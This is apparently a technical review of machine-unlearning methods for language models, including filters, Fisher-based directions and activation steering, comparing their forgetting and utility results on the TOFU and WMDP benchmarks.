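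However, the sum can be large even when the objectives conflict. Components of 3 and −1 conflict too, but their sum of 2 might be large enough for SSU to keep. When unlearning starts, the retain gradient is often too close to zero to cancel much, so SSU may keep the shared template simply because it is strong. Bai and colleagues considered measuring the alignment of the two gradients directly but decided against it because of the extra computation. They report an average gain of 0.0125 on TOFU.

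### One starting point for the whole run

Xie and colleagues compute all the gradients at $w_0$ and keep $Q$ fixed while the weights move. The Fisher approximation is valid only for small changes, and the matrices change during training, as Lee and colleagues found with AIM. Recomputing $Q$ periodically would keep it current, but each update would require new gradients for every sample.

The matrices also depend on which model the probe starts from. The probe starts as a small base model that was never trained on the forget set or on the invented authors in TOFU's retain set, so both sets produce large gradients. A model fine-tuned on all of TOFU has memorised both sets, so its gradients on observed answers are close to zero. If the probe started from that model, the signals would be much weaker, and a small difference in how well the model had memorised the two sets could distort the ratio.

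For a similar reason, Xie and colleagues compute the directions from the ordinary loss on answer tokens for both sets, not from their retain loss. The retain loss is a KL divergence from the starting model, so its gradient is zero at $w_0$. Using the same loss for both sets also makes the two matrices comparable.

A low-rank adapter usually starts with $B=0$, so that the correction $BA$ has no effect at first. The gradient for $A$ is then also zero, because it is a multiple of $B^\top$. If the probe's adapter starts this way, every direction in $Q$ contains changes to $B$ only, and the projected forget gradient cannot change $A$. $A$, which is usually random at the start, would then determine which input features the forget update can use.

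### Fisher's other method

The statistician Ronald Fisher also introduced the linear discriminant, a method for telling two groups of data apart. It is easy to confuse with Fisher information here because both lead to a generalized eigenvalue problem. In the discriminant, the numerator measures the distance between the group averages along a direction, and the denominator measures the spread within the groups:

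$$J(u)=\frac{u^\top S_B\,u}{u^\top\Sigma\,u}$$

*FisherDistill* (2026), which uses the discriminant to compare real and generated images, shows that two groups yield only one useful direction, $\Sigma^{-1}(m_1-m_2)$. This is the difference between the two groups' averages, adjusted for the spread.

When the data are activations, this direction distinguishes forget prompts from retain prompts, but changing the activations along it may not affect the answers. Suppose one entry of the activations is always 4 on forget prompts and 0 on retain prompts, and later layers don't use it. The discriminant would select this entry, although its Fisher information would be zero. Conversely, if the gradients average zero on both sets but are twice as large on the forget set, the ratio of Fisher responses is 4, while a discriminant applied to the gradients finds no difference between the averages.

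Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, use one vector to detect memorised programs and another to suppress them. They work with two code-writing models, each with 7 billion parameters, and change the activations at one layer while the model runs. The first vector, $w$, comes from a damped linear discriminant and scores how strongly each activation resembles the forget set. If the score is high enough, the method subtracts a multiple of the second vector, $v$. They compute $v$ from the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations by solving an eigenvalue problem. The solution can have either sign, so they choose the one for which subtracting $v$ should raise the loss on the code to be forgotten.

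The vectors $w$ and $v$ pointed in quite different directions at most layers. When Shan and colleagues used $w$ for both purposes, the models reproduced more of the forgotten code in all four combinations of model and data set, so a good detector is not necessarily a good direction for change. Replacing the discriminant with the plain difference between averages suppressed the forgotten code more strongly, but raised perplexity on retained code (the exponential of the average loss) from 1.7–3.0 to 10–220. Adjusting for spread therefore seems essential for sparing retained code.

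### Directions in activations

Activations have far fewer dimensions than an adapter has weights, so methods that use them can store full matrices and need no gradients. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, compute such directions in closed form. They leave the weights unchanged and add a correction to the activations at ten layers while the model reads a prompt:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,M h_*,\qquad M=TP$$

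Here $h_*$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The construction has three parts:

- **Projection:** $P$ keeps the 75 per cent of activation directions that retained prompts use least.
- **Push:** $r$ is the average activation after a forget question and its true answer, minus the average after the same question and "I don't know". A negative $\alpha$ moves the activations away from the answer and towards the refusal.
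- **Fit:** $T$ is a least-squares solution that makes $TPh_*$ close to $r$ on forget prompts. A penalty on the size of $TP$, with a coefficient of 10, keeps the solution stable.

The fit uses the same target $r$ for every forget prompt, so $M$ can be written as $r\,q^\top$, where $q$ is a vector. The correction always points along $r$, and its strength is $q^\top h_*$, which should be near 1 on forget prompts and near 0 on retained ones. Like UNBIND, Nullify therefore combines a detector with a separate direction for change, but Nullify's detector relies on a retain-only projection, without balancing forget-side effects against retain-side ones.

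Zhai and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. With ten authors to forget, they report the following results, taking the SimNPO figures from Fan and colleagues:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, retain set | Answer probability, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
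| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Nullify | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Nullify protected retained answers much better than SimNPO, but their probability still fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Model utility again did not reflect this drop. With 20 authors to forget, forget quality was 0.58 and model utility was again 0.62.

The protection is only approximate, although Zhai and colleagues present it as a consequence of the construction. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activation dimensions per layer, so $P$ keeps 3,072 of them. The 3,800 retained questions may use nearly all 4,096 to some extent, in which case retained prompts use many of the directions in $P$ a little.

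When Zhai and colleagues removed the projection, model utility was 0.36 at the best strength they found and 0.01 at a higher one, presumably because the detector also responded to retained prompts. When they replaced $r$ with a random vector of the same length, model utility stayed at 0.60 and forget quality fell to 0.47, still far above Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.05 for meaningful forgetting. Much of the method's selectivity therefore seems to come from detecting the right prompts, and less from the direction of $r$.

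Forget quality also varied with the penalty coefficient, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97 for coefficients between 0.3 and 300, even with the best strength for each value. Zhai and colleagues chose the strength separately for each benchmark, so forget quality on a new deletion request may be lower than 0.96. On Qwen3-8B, with 20 authors to forget, forget quality was 0.64, but ROUGE-L on retained questions fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

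Preparing the correction takes 3.2 minutes on one GPU because it requires only the activations from running the model on each prompt, not gradients. But activations show what a layer receives, not how the output responds to a change at that layer. The Fisher matrices over weights include both, so they can separate prompts that have the same activations but differ in how the output responds.

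## How well do discriminative directions work in tests?

Discriminative directions distinguished forget questions from similar retain questions very well in the one system built on them, Controlled Behavioral Divergence (CBD), which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026. Once the forget set was large, the directions did this far better than a retain-only projection. CBD uses them to train a filter that controls which questions a large model answers. The large model never changes, so the results are evidence about separating the two sets, not about removing knowledge. Methods that edit the model with related mathematics have had more mixed results.

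### A filter in front of an unchanged model

Xie and colleagues designed CBD for companies that use a large model through an API that returns only text, so they can't change the model's weights or see its token probabilities. CBD therefore adds the probe model and its frozen copy, the reference, which both start as TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). The probe learns the answers in the forget set along the discriminative directions, and a KL penalty keeps its predictions on retained data close to the reference's.

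Each incoming question then goes through three steps:

1. Both small models read the same text, and CBD compares their predictions token by token. For open questions the text includes an answer, and for multiple-choice questions the comparison uses positions near the answer option.
2. CBD averages the differences into a score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the reference answers the question. Otherwise the large model does.

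The difference at token $t$ is a KL divergence averaged over both directions:

$$d_t=\tfrac12\left[\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{probe}})+\text{KL}(p_{\text{probe}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the probe gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, the difference is 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.10, the difference is only 0.002. A question about film adaptations of Adib Jarrah's books should score high, because the probe has learned the answer and the reference has not. The same question about Femi Oluwatoyin should score low, as long as the probe has learned facts about Jarrah and not just how TOFU answers questions about films.

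The large model still contains all the information about Jarrah, and anyone who queries it without the filter can retrieve it. Xie and colleagues accept this and claim only to reduce exposure of the data.

### Two bases compared

To test the directions themselves, Xie and colleagues built a second version of CBD whose probe used a retain-only projection based on activations, and gave both versions the same training budget. They compared the two by area under the ROC curve (AUC), as in the LACUNA experiment. Here AUC is the probability that a random forget question scores higher than a random retain question, so guessing gives 0.5.

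| Data | Discriminative basis | Retain-only basis |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 2 authors to forget | 0.993 | 0.956 |
| TOFU, 10 authors | 0.987 | 0.582 |
| TOFU, 20 authors | 0.960 | 0.478 |
| WMDP | 0.976 | 0.808 |

With 20 authors, the discriminative version caught 93 per cent of forget questions at its chosen threshold and wrongly diverted 3 per cent of retain questions. The retain-only version caught 3.3 per cent, too few to be useful as a filter. Using too few discriminative directions also lowered detection, but using more than in the main experiments changed little. Adding directions did not noticeably bring back the shared template within the range that Xie and colleagues tried.

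The collapse of the retain-only basis fits their explanation that a larger forget set covers more of the shared templates. Wang and colleagues, who also project away from retained activations, did well when forgetting two authors but clearly failed to match the retrained reference when forgetting ten. But the number of questions may instead matter because it changes how much training each question gets. The probe trains for a fixed number of steps. If that number was the same for every split, each of the 400 questions about 20 authors was trained on a tenth as often as each of the 40 questions about two authors, and a projection that slows learning would do worst on the largest split.

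These results are compatible with the gains Zhou and colleagues got from projecting away retained gradients, because the two projections protect very different subspaces. The retain-only basis in CBD contains enough activation directions to cover a chosen share of the retained energy, and it stays fixed during training. When the forget and retain prompts share a template, those directions also carry much of the forget prompts' activations. Zhou and colleagues collect gradient directions during unlearning and block only a few per weight matrix, so nearly all of the forget update stays intact.

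The starting models also differ. Zhou and colleagues start from a model already trained on the authors in both the forget and retained sets. The probe in CBD has been trained on neither, so one of the first things it can learn from the forget set is how TOFU answers are phrased, which also changes its predictions on retained questions. Finally, Zhou and colleagues compare their projection with no projection, while Xie and colleagues compare one projection with another, so both can be right that their method helps. Neither paper compares discriminative directions with projection of current gradients, which would be more informative.

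### Forgetting and utility on TOFU

CBD preserved retained answers much better than the methods that Xie and colleagues compared it with. The table gives a selection of their results for forgetting 20 authors, in per cent:

| Model | ROUGE-L, forget set | Answer probability, forget set | ROUGE-L, retain set | Answer probability, retain set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.9 | 78.4 | 91.4 | 96.3 | 75.4 |
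| Retrained reference | 39.9 | 32.8 | 87.7 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| DPO with KL penalty | 43.6 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 93.0 | 65.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 34.4 | 35.9 | 33.4 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| ULD | 18.7 | 75.9 | 35.8 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| CBD | 38.2 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 94.6 | 74.9 |

The model utility scores in this table are on a different scale from those in other papers, which give 0.62 for the same fine-tuned Llama-2 model before unlearning. Only comparisons within the table are therefore reliable.

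The high retained scores follow almost directly from the routing. A retained question that passes the filter gets exactly the same answer as before, while one that doesn't gets its answer from a small model with no knowledge of the author. CBD therefore leaves most retained questions undamaged, and the rest, about 3 in 100, lose their answer completely.

Forgetting is also all or nothing for each question, which the averages hide. If the 93 per cent detection rate holds for the whole forget set, about 28 of its 400 questions still reach the large model, which answers them as well as before. The ROUGE-L score of 38.2 would then average near-perfect recall on those 28 with a score of about 34 on the rest. That average is close to the retrained reference's 39.9, but the reference doesn't fully recall the answer to any question. Forget quality, which compares whole distributions, might have shown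 the difference, but Xie and colleagues don't report it. They do report average truth-ratio scores, which are 76.5 for CBD and 69.2 for the retrained reference.

### The rival that did better with two authors

Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), introduced in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024), beat CBD on the smallest split. It also trains a small helper model to remember the forget set. The helper is built from the first eight of the large model's 32 layers and is trained to make every token equally likely on retained data. At each token, ULD subtracts a multiple of the helper's logits (raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) from the large model's. This makes the forgotten answer less likely. It should not change answers to retained questions, because the helper's scores there are flat. ULD needs the large model's logits, which an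 API may not provide.

Xie and colleagues rank methods by dividing model utility by the average of ROUGE-L and answer probability on the forget set. With two authors to forget, ULD scored 4.39 and CBD 2.49. Gradient difference also beat CBD, at 3.36, although its utility dropped to 57. Forgetting more than necessary raises this ratio, and the reference model, retrained without the forget set, scores only 1.98. ULD's ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors was 12.8, against 40.8 for the reference, so its answers were much further from the truth than not knowing about the authors would explain. Still, ULD's utility was slightly higher than CBD's, at 76.1 against 75.3.

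On the larger splits, ULD fell behind in Xie and colleagues' tests, but their version of it may have lacked an essential ingredient. Ji and colleagues report that ULD kept a retained ROUGE-L of 85.9 with 20 authors to forget, not 35.8. They add two kinds of text to the helper's training data: paraphrases of the forget set, and false statements about the forgotten authors, which the helper must treat like retained data. Their results with and without these additions were as follows:

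| Training data for the helper | Forget quality | ROUGE-L, forget set | ROUGE-L, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.0000001 | 13.7 | 34.1 |
| With false statements | 0.000000001 | 43.8 | 84.1 |
| With paraphrases | 0.51 | 12.7 | 72.3 |
| With both | 0.52 | 42.4 | 86.4 |

Xie and colleagues' figures for ULD, 18.7 on the forget set and 35.8 on the retain set, look like those in the first row. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they used the additional data. If they left it out, their table badly understates ULD's performance.

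ULD's helper does much the same job as the probe, but it learns without any projection. Adding false statements to its training data raised ULD's retained score by 50 points, presumably because these statements share the template and the author's name with the forget set, leaving only the true facts to distinguish it. Better-chosen training data may therefore provide a good part of the benefit of a discriminative basis, though nobody has combined the two.

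### The cost on WMDP

On WMDP, CBD reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the dangerous questions from 51.0 to 25.7 per cent, about the level of guessing. MMLU accuracy fell from 59.0 to 52.7 per cent. Among the baselines, gradient ascent with a KL penalty came closest to CBD on WMDP, at 26.4 per cent, but its MMLU accuracy was only 29.0 per cent. NPO with further training kept MMLU accuracy at 56.0 per cent but reduced WMDP accuracy only to 42.4 per cent.

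A loss of 6.3 points implies that the filter diverted many harmless questions to TinyLlama. If TinyLlama guesses on the questions it receives and these are of average difficulty, it must have received about 19 per cent of MMLU. That estimate would also fit the overall routing accuracy of 88.7 per cent, if that figure weights dangerous and harmless questions equally and the filter caught about 96 per cent of the dangerous ones. It would also make the filter about six times as likely to divert a harmless exam question as a question about a retained TOFU author. MMLU accuracy ranged from 50.5 to 52.7 across the training steps Xie and colleagues checked, and the headline figure is the highest of these.

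Their eleven baselines don't include RMU, the method that its designers made for WMDP. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested it on the same model alongside their own method, K-FADE:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | 25.8 | 25.4 | 59.0 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 58.4 | 57.5 |
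| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 58.4 | 57.2 |

RMU and K-FADE left slightly more of the dangerous knowledge in place than CBD did, but they lowered MMLU scores by about one point instead of six. Someone who can edit the model's weights therefore has little reason to prefer CBD here, though CBD has the advantage of working without that access.

### Weak points in the design

On TOFU, Xie and colleagues chose the threshold with validation questions from both sets, but they don't say where these questions came from. Every TOFU question about a forgotten author is in the forget set, so the validation questions probably overlap with the test. This overlap would affect the detection rates but not the comparison of bases, which uses the area under the ROC curve and so doesn't depend on the threshold.

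The detection rates may also come from a smaller sample. A rate of 3.33 per cent is not a whole number of questions out of 400. It does fit 10 out of 300, just as 93.00 per cent fits 279 out of 300. (An average over three runs on all 400 questions would fit too.)

Training questions are a poor test of a filter because real users will word their own questions. The probe is trained on the 400 questions and answers in the forget set, then tested on whether it recognises those same questions. Testing on training questions is normal in unlearning because the forget set is exactly what the model must forget.

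The WMDP experiment gives more evidence of how the method handles new questions. Xie and colleagues used the same 600 forget samples and 1,200 retain samples to train the probe, find the directions and set the threshold, then tested on the full benchmarks. They don't state that the samples were separate from the test questions, and the samples probably weren't, since the 600 cover chemistry and the public WMDP training text does not. But 600 is only 16 per cent of the 3,668 dangerous questions, and if the filter had caught only those, accuracy would have stayed near 47 per cent. The filter must have recognised thousands of questions it had never seen, although it may have done so partly by style, because different people wrote WMDP and MMLU.

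Xie and colleagues did not test reworded questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) finds that existing unlearning methods often fail when users simply ask for the forgotten facts in another format. A filter is especially vulnerable because any question it misses reaches a model that has unlearned nothing. Ji and colleagues also had trouble with rewording. Their forget quality score, which uses a paraphrase of the true answer, was close to zero until they trained the helper on paraphrases. Xie and colleagues describe no such training for the probe.

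The comparison of bases also lacks its most obvious control, a probe trained without any projection. Without that control, we can't tell how much the discriminative directions help and how much the retain-only projection hurts. An unprojected probe might reach 0.95 with 20 authors, or it might do no better than the 0.478 of the retain-only version.

A random basis would be the other natural control. But in an adapter with 5 million weights, 100 random directions would capture about 0.002 per cent of the squared length of the forget gradient, so the probe would learn almost nothing. Random combinations of the forget gradients would be a fairer test, because they would show whether the ratio adds any benefit beyond restricting the update to a few directions that matter for the forget set.

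Because CBD is a filter, it should also be compared with simpler filters. Xie and colleagues mention ECO, which uses a trained classifier to spot questions about forgotten material, but they don't test it. Even a filter that matches a list of names could be a strong baseline on TOFU, since GPT-4 was instructed to put the author's full name in the question.

Xie and colleagues have released their code, so others could run most of these checks with little compute. Training the probe and finding the directions takes about three minutes on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. No independent replication seems to have appeared so far.

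### Using the idea to edit the model itself

There also seems to be no published method that computes several directions from the full forget-to-retain eigenproblem over weights, as CBD does, and then uses them to unlearn the target model. The computation is feasible, at least with activations. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) uses a similar eigenproblem when fine-tuning models on new tasks, to keep them from losing old knowledge. It puts the new task in the numerator and the original training data in the denominator. *QR-Erase* (2026) edits a model to make it forget by subtracting directions learned from the forget set, but it first removes the parts of them that lie in the retain subspace, so it is another retain-only projection and doesn't use a ratio.

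K-FADE comes closest. Like Lee and colleagues' AIM, it multiplies the average forget gradient by the inverse of a damped retain matrix. AIM keeps only one score per weight, whereas McKinney and colleagues keep much of the information about how weights act together. They treat the layers as independent, and within each layer they assume that the input activations $h$ are independent of the vectors $\delta$ that describe how the loss responds to the layer's output. The Fisher matrix of a layer then splits into two small ones:

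$$F_r\approx\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full Fisher matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million. A projection based on retained activations uses only the first factor. K-FADE also uses the second, so it can still change weights along an activation that retained prompts share if the change would hardly affect the model's answers to those prompts. K-FADE samples the answers from the model, so it estimates the true Fisher matrix rather than the empirical one.

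In McKinney and colleagues' tests on TOFU, with Llama-2-7B and 20 authors to forget, one such step brought the model close to the retrained reference on the forget set but still badly damaged retained answers. SOUL, an earlier method, uses only the diagonal.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
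| SOUL | below 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Of the three methods, K-FADE had by far the best forget quality and the best retained score, but it still lost nearly half of what the model should have kept. With ten authors, its retained score was 0.61. Its output was also sometimes broken. When asked about the genre of Hina Ameen, a forgotten author, the model repeated variations on her name, whereas the retrained reference model gave a wrong but plausible genre.

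McKinney and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that is missing for CBD. On Phi-1.5, again with 20 authors, they replaced the two-factor matrix with its diagonal. The diagonal version could also reach high forget quality, but only by disturbing retained outputs much more. This supports the argument that scores for single weights do not capture combinations of changes that would spare retained answers.

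Even so, K-FADE seems to suppress knowledge more than remove it. Another 200 steps of training restored nearly all of the WMDP biology score. Training on general Wikipedia text restored less than training on related biology papers.

A more direct test of discriminative directions against retain-only protection comes from Xiao and colleagues, who tested the two parts of ReGLU, its discriminative starting point and its retain-only penalty, separately on WMDP. With gradient difference as the objective, accuracy on the dangerous questions was as follows (lower is better):

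| Adapter | Biology | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start, no penalty | 58.0 | 37.3 | 47.7 |
| Discriminative start only | 54.0 | 25.8 | 39.9 |
| Retain-only penalty only | 44.6 | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| Both | 41.8 | 28.4 | 35.1 |

The two parts helped equally on average but in different subjects. The discriminative start reduced cybersecurity performance to the level of guessing but barely affected biology, while the penalty did the reverse. With the inverted hinge loss, each part alone again did about equally well on average, and combining them again worked best. In this experiment, discriminative directions worked better alongside retain-only protection than in place of it.

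Xiao and colleagues also varied $\beta$, the weight of the retain set when choosing the starting directions. This made a large difference to accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, which was 38.2 per cent at a weight of 0.1, 30.1 at 0.3 and 42.6 at 0.7. On TOFU with 20 authors, where forget and retain questions look far more alike, the logarithm of forget quality was −2.2 at a weight of 0.1, −2.1 at 0.3 and −2.3 at 0.5, and only higher weights made it clearly worse. These differences are too small to be meaningful, because other tables in the paper give −1.1 and −1.4 for ReGLU on this split. Weighting the retain set more heavily therefore brought no measurable gain on the data for which discriminative directions should matter most. However, the weight affects only where training starts, while the retain loss and the penalty act on every later step.

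## When does the separation break down?

Separation fails completely when forget and retain prompts respond to every weight change in the same proportion, because no direction then affects one set more than the other. It becomes unreliable when the sampled prompts or the starting weights no longer resemble those in actual use. The clearest example is when harmless questions are asked next to forgotten material. In one such test, a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.5 per cent, down from 55.9 before unlearning, although its ordinary MMLU score had hardly changed. Even a model that separates the two sets perfectly may still contain the information it was supposed to lose.

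### When both sets respond equally

Suppose that the forget and retain Fisher matrices are the same matrix $F$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the damped ratio that Xie and colleagues maximise is then

$$\lambda=\frac{v^\top F v}{v^\top F v+\mu}<1$$

Every change disturbs retained outputs as much as forgotten ones, and damping lowers the ratio below 1. The algorithm still returns the $k$ directions with the highest ratios. Because the ratio now rises with the response, these are the directions with the largest responses in both sets. With $\mu=0.1$, a response of 9 gives a ratio of 0.99 and a response of 1 gives 0.91. The forget update would then act mainly on the shared template.

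Checking the eigenvalues before unlearning would reveal the problem, but a large eigenvalue does not always mean that a direction is specific to the target. If the forget gradients are twice as long as the retain gradients in every direction, then $F_f=4F_r$ and all the eigenvalues approach 4, although no direction is more specific to the target than another. A useful direction needs an eigenvalue well above the others.

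TOFU comes closer to this limit as the forget set grows. All its authors come from one form, so with enough of them on each side the two average matrices should look much alike. Only the individual facts still distinguish the matrices, and each fact counts for less in a larger average. In the invented example, every gradient has a template part of squared length 1 and a specific part of squared length 4. A direction specific to one of $n$ forgotten authors then has a forget response of $4/n$. If no retained author's gradient has a component in that direction, its ratio is $4/(n\mu)$. With $\mu=0.1$, this is 20 for two authors and 2 for 20 authors. At 45 authors it is 0.89, just below the template's 0.91. Xie and colleagues' tests on real data did not reach that point, and detection was still good with 20 authors.

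### Too few samples

The directions come from sampled gradients, so a fact that no sample covers has no direction of its own. With 20 TOFU authors to forget, or 400 questions, Xie and colleagues found that 100 or 200 forget samples were too few and 300, three quarters of the forget set, were enough. So many might be necessary because, in Kim and colleagues' measurements, the specific part of a gradient seemed to belong to a single fact and not to everything about an author. A sampled question about an author's birthplace would then contribute little to forgetting her awards. Other datasets may need a different share. On WMDP, 600 samples were enough for the filter to recognise thousands of other questions, which have a field and perhaps a style in common.

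The retain sample is also likely to have gaps, which make harmful directions look harmless. If one retained prompt in 100 depends on a direction, a random sample of 100 prompts misses all such prompts 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 misses them 5 per cent of the time. One could test for this by recomputing the ratios on retained prompts that were not used to choose the directions. If a high ratio fell steeply, that would mean it came from a gap in the sample.

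A larger random sample helps only if the pool contains the prompts that matter. If the pool holds only encyclopaedia articles, no sample from it, however large, will include the questions people type into a chatbot.

### When requests keep arriving

The Fisher matrices describe the model at one set of weights, and Lee and colleagues saw their importance scores change considerably within a single unlearning run. The problem is larger for a company that receives deletion requests every month, because each new unlearning run starts from a model that earlier runs have changed.

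Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, distinguish two ways that successive unlearning requests reduce a model's utility. In accumulative decline, the damage from each request adds up. In cascading degradation, earlier requests also weaken the model's memory of data it has not yet been asked to forget. When a request to forget that data arrives, unlearning at the usual strength goes too far and does more damage than it would to a model with no earlier unlearning. They expect this to be worst when successive requests cover similar data, such as posts by different users of one website.

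A simple logistic model shows how this can happen. Its gradient on an example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. This factor is 0.01 at $p=0.99$ and 0.5 at $p=0.5$, so gradient ascent takes a first step 50 times as large on the half-forgotten example, although there is less to forget. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for two correlated data sets, where unlearning the first always makes the model change more while it unlearns the second.

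They tested it with Phi-1.5 by dividing 20 TOFU authors into five requests of four authors each. The table gives the model's utility after each request. (Their utility measure also includes the completion of general text, so it differs slightly from TOFU's.)

| After request | NPO with further training | Task vectors | ALKN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
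| 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Under NPO, the fifth request reduced utility three times as much as the first. The probabilities of the answers in later requests had already dropped substantially before those requests were run. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues ran each request separately, starting from the original model and matching the amount of forgetting, each one did less damage. The damage from a sequence of requests is therefore not just the sum of what each request does alone. This doesn't show that over-forgetting causes the extra damage, because retained answers that have already become uncertain also have larger gradients and are easier to damage further.

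Their own method, ALKN, supports the over-forgetting account more directly. It builds on task vectors. While training the copy of the model on the data to forget, it multiplies the loss on each token by

$$\tilde y=\sigma\big(s\,(p-1)\big)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability before the request and $s$ is a constant. The factor is 0.5 for a token the model is certain of. With $s=4$, it falls to 0.12 at a probability of one half, so half-forgotten tokens contribute much less. Without this factor, the model forgot the last four authors more thoroughly than necessary (their ROUGE-L was 0.23 instead of 0.33), and final utility dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

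ALKN also limits which weights each request may change, and lowers the learning rate for weights that earlier requests changed a lot. The printed rule for choosing weights seems to have the wrong sign, because it favours weights whose forget and retain gradients agree, and subtracting a task vector moves those weights in the direction that raises both losses. Wuerkaixi and colleagues put the total loss of utility at less than 0.06, which is correct only if measured from the end of the first request. Measured from the original model, the loss is 0.07.

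Computing new matrices for every request corrects the discriminative directions but cannot restore what earlier requests have damaged. Half-forgotten facts may also behave like facts the model never learned, which caused most of the harm to retained answers in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

### Harmless questions next to forgotten material

A biology teacher might ask which pigment makes plants green in a document that also mentions biosecurity. The answer is harmless and the model should still give it, but a typical retain set contains no prompts like this. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call performance on such prompts "forget-adjacent utility". They measure it by adding context from the forgotten field to a harmless question without changing the correct answer.

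Their three tests use questions from MMLU:

- **MMLU Perturbed:** One wrong answer option becomes a term from the forgotten field. For example, a question about what a keloid is (a mass of scar tissue) gets "SARS-CoV-2" as its fourth option.
- **WMDP→MMLU:** A complete WMDP question with its answer comes before the harmless question.
- **Bio-MNCP:** The same question appears twice, once with the label "general biology" and once with "biosecurity risk". The question itself may be about accounting.

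Ling and colleagues compared unlearning methods on two models. In the table, RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training, and RA² is their own method. The figures are percentage accuracies, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
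| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before unlearning | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

On Zephyr, the two RMU variants and RA² score within about one point of each other on MMLU. Putting a WMDP question in front of the MMLU question reduces both RMU variants to roughly the level of guessing. The original model loses only two points with the same prefix, so the prefix is not confusing in itself. RA² does much better than the RMU variants but still loses a quarter of the original score.

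In one example, Ling and colleagues asked which pigment makes plants green. The RMU model gave the correct answer, but when they added a note that the prompt came from a biosecurity review, it output "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model still output "chlorophyll".

Bio-MNCP is weaker evidence. The single-run scores all match whole numbers of questions out of 64. If the test has only 64 questions, each score is uncertain by about six points, and repeating the unlearning with ten random seeds does not reduce that uncertainty. This would explain why RA² scored 56.7 per cent under the biosecurity label when the original Zephyr scored 53.1. The paper's error bars also probably contain a copying mistake, because seven of the eight standard deviations for RMU-LAT are identical to those for a different method.

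Ratios computed from ordinary retain data could make this failure worse. Suppose a direction matters whenever a prompt mentions biosecurity. Its forget response is 4, and its response on an ordinary retain set is 0 because none of those prompts mention the subject. With $\mu=0.1$, its ratio is 40, far above the 3.6 of a truly target-specific direction with responses of 4 and 1. Now suppose half of the retain sample is harmless questions that mention biosecurity, and the first direction's response on those is 3. Its average retain response rises to 1.5 and its ratio falls to 2.5. If the other direction's responses stay the same, the ranking reverses, even though the criterion is the same and only the retained prompts have changed.

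### From attraction to repulsion

Ling and colleagues attribute the damage to where unlearning moves the activations of forget prompts. Moving them away from their original position is enough to suppress the answer. But if they end up in a region that no retained text reaches, later layers cannot process them normally, and unlearning also moves the activations of harmless prompts that partly resemble the forget set into the same region.

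RA² therefore moves the activations of forget text towards those of retained text. It collects activations from Wikipedia text at one layer (the seventh in Zephyr) and selects 5,000 that lie far apart as anchors. For each token of a forget text, it finds the nearest anchors (three in Zephyr) and trains the model to turn the token's activation towards their weighted average. A second loss term keeps the next layer's activations on retained text close to their original values.

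A short argument shows what the anchors achieve. Treat the retained activations near a token as a flat patch. Let $d$ be the token's distance from the patch and $\delta$ the most that the target can be from it. Moving a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to the target gives a new distance of

$$d_{\text{new}}\le(1-\gamma)\,d+\gamma\,\delta$$

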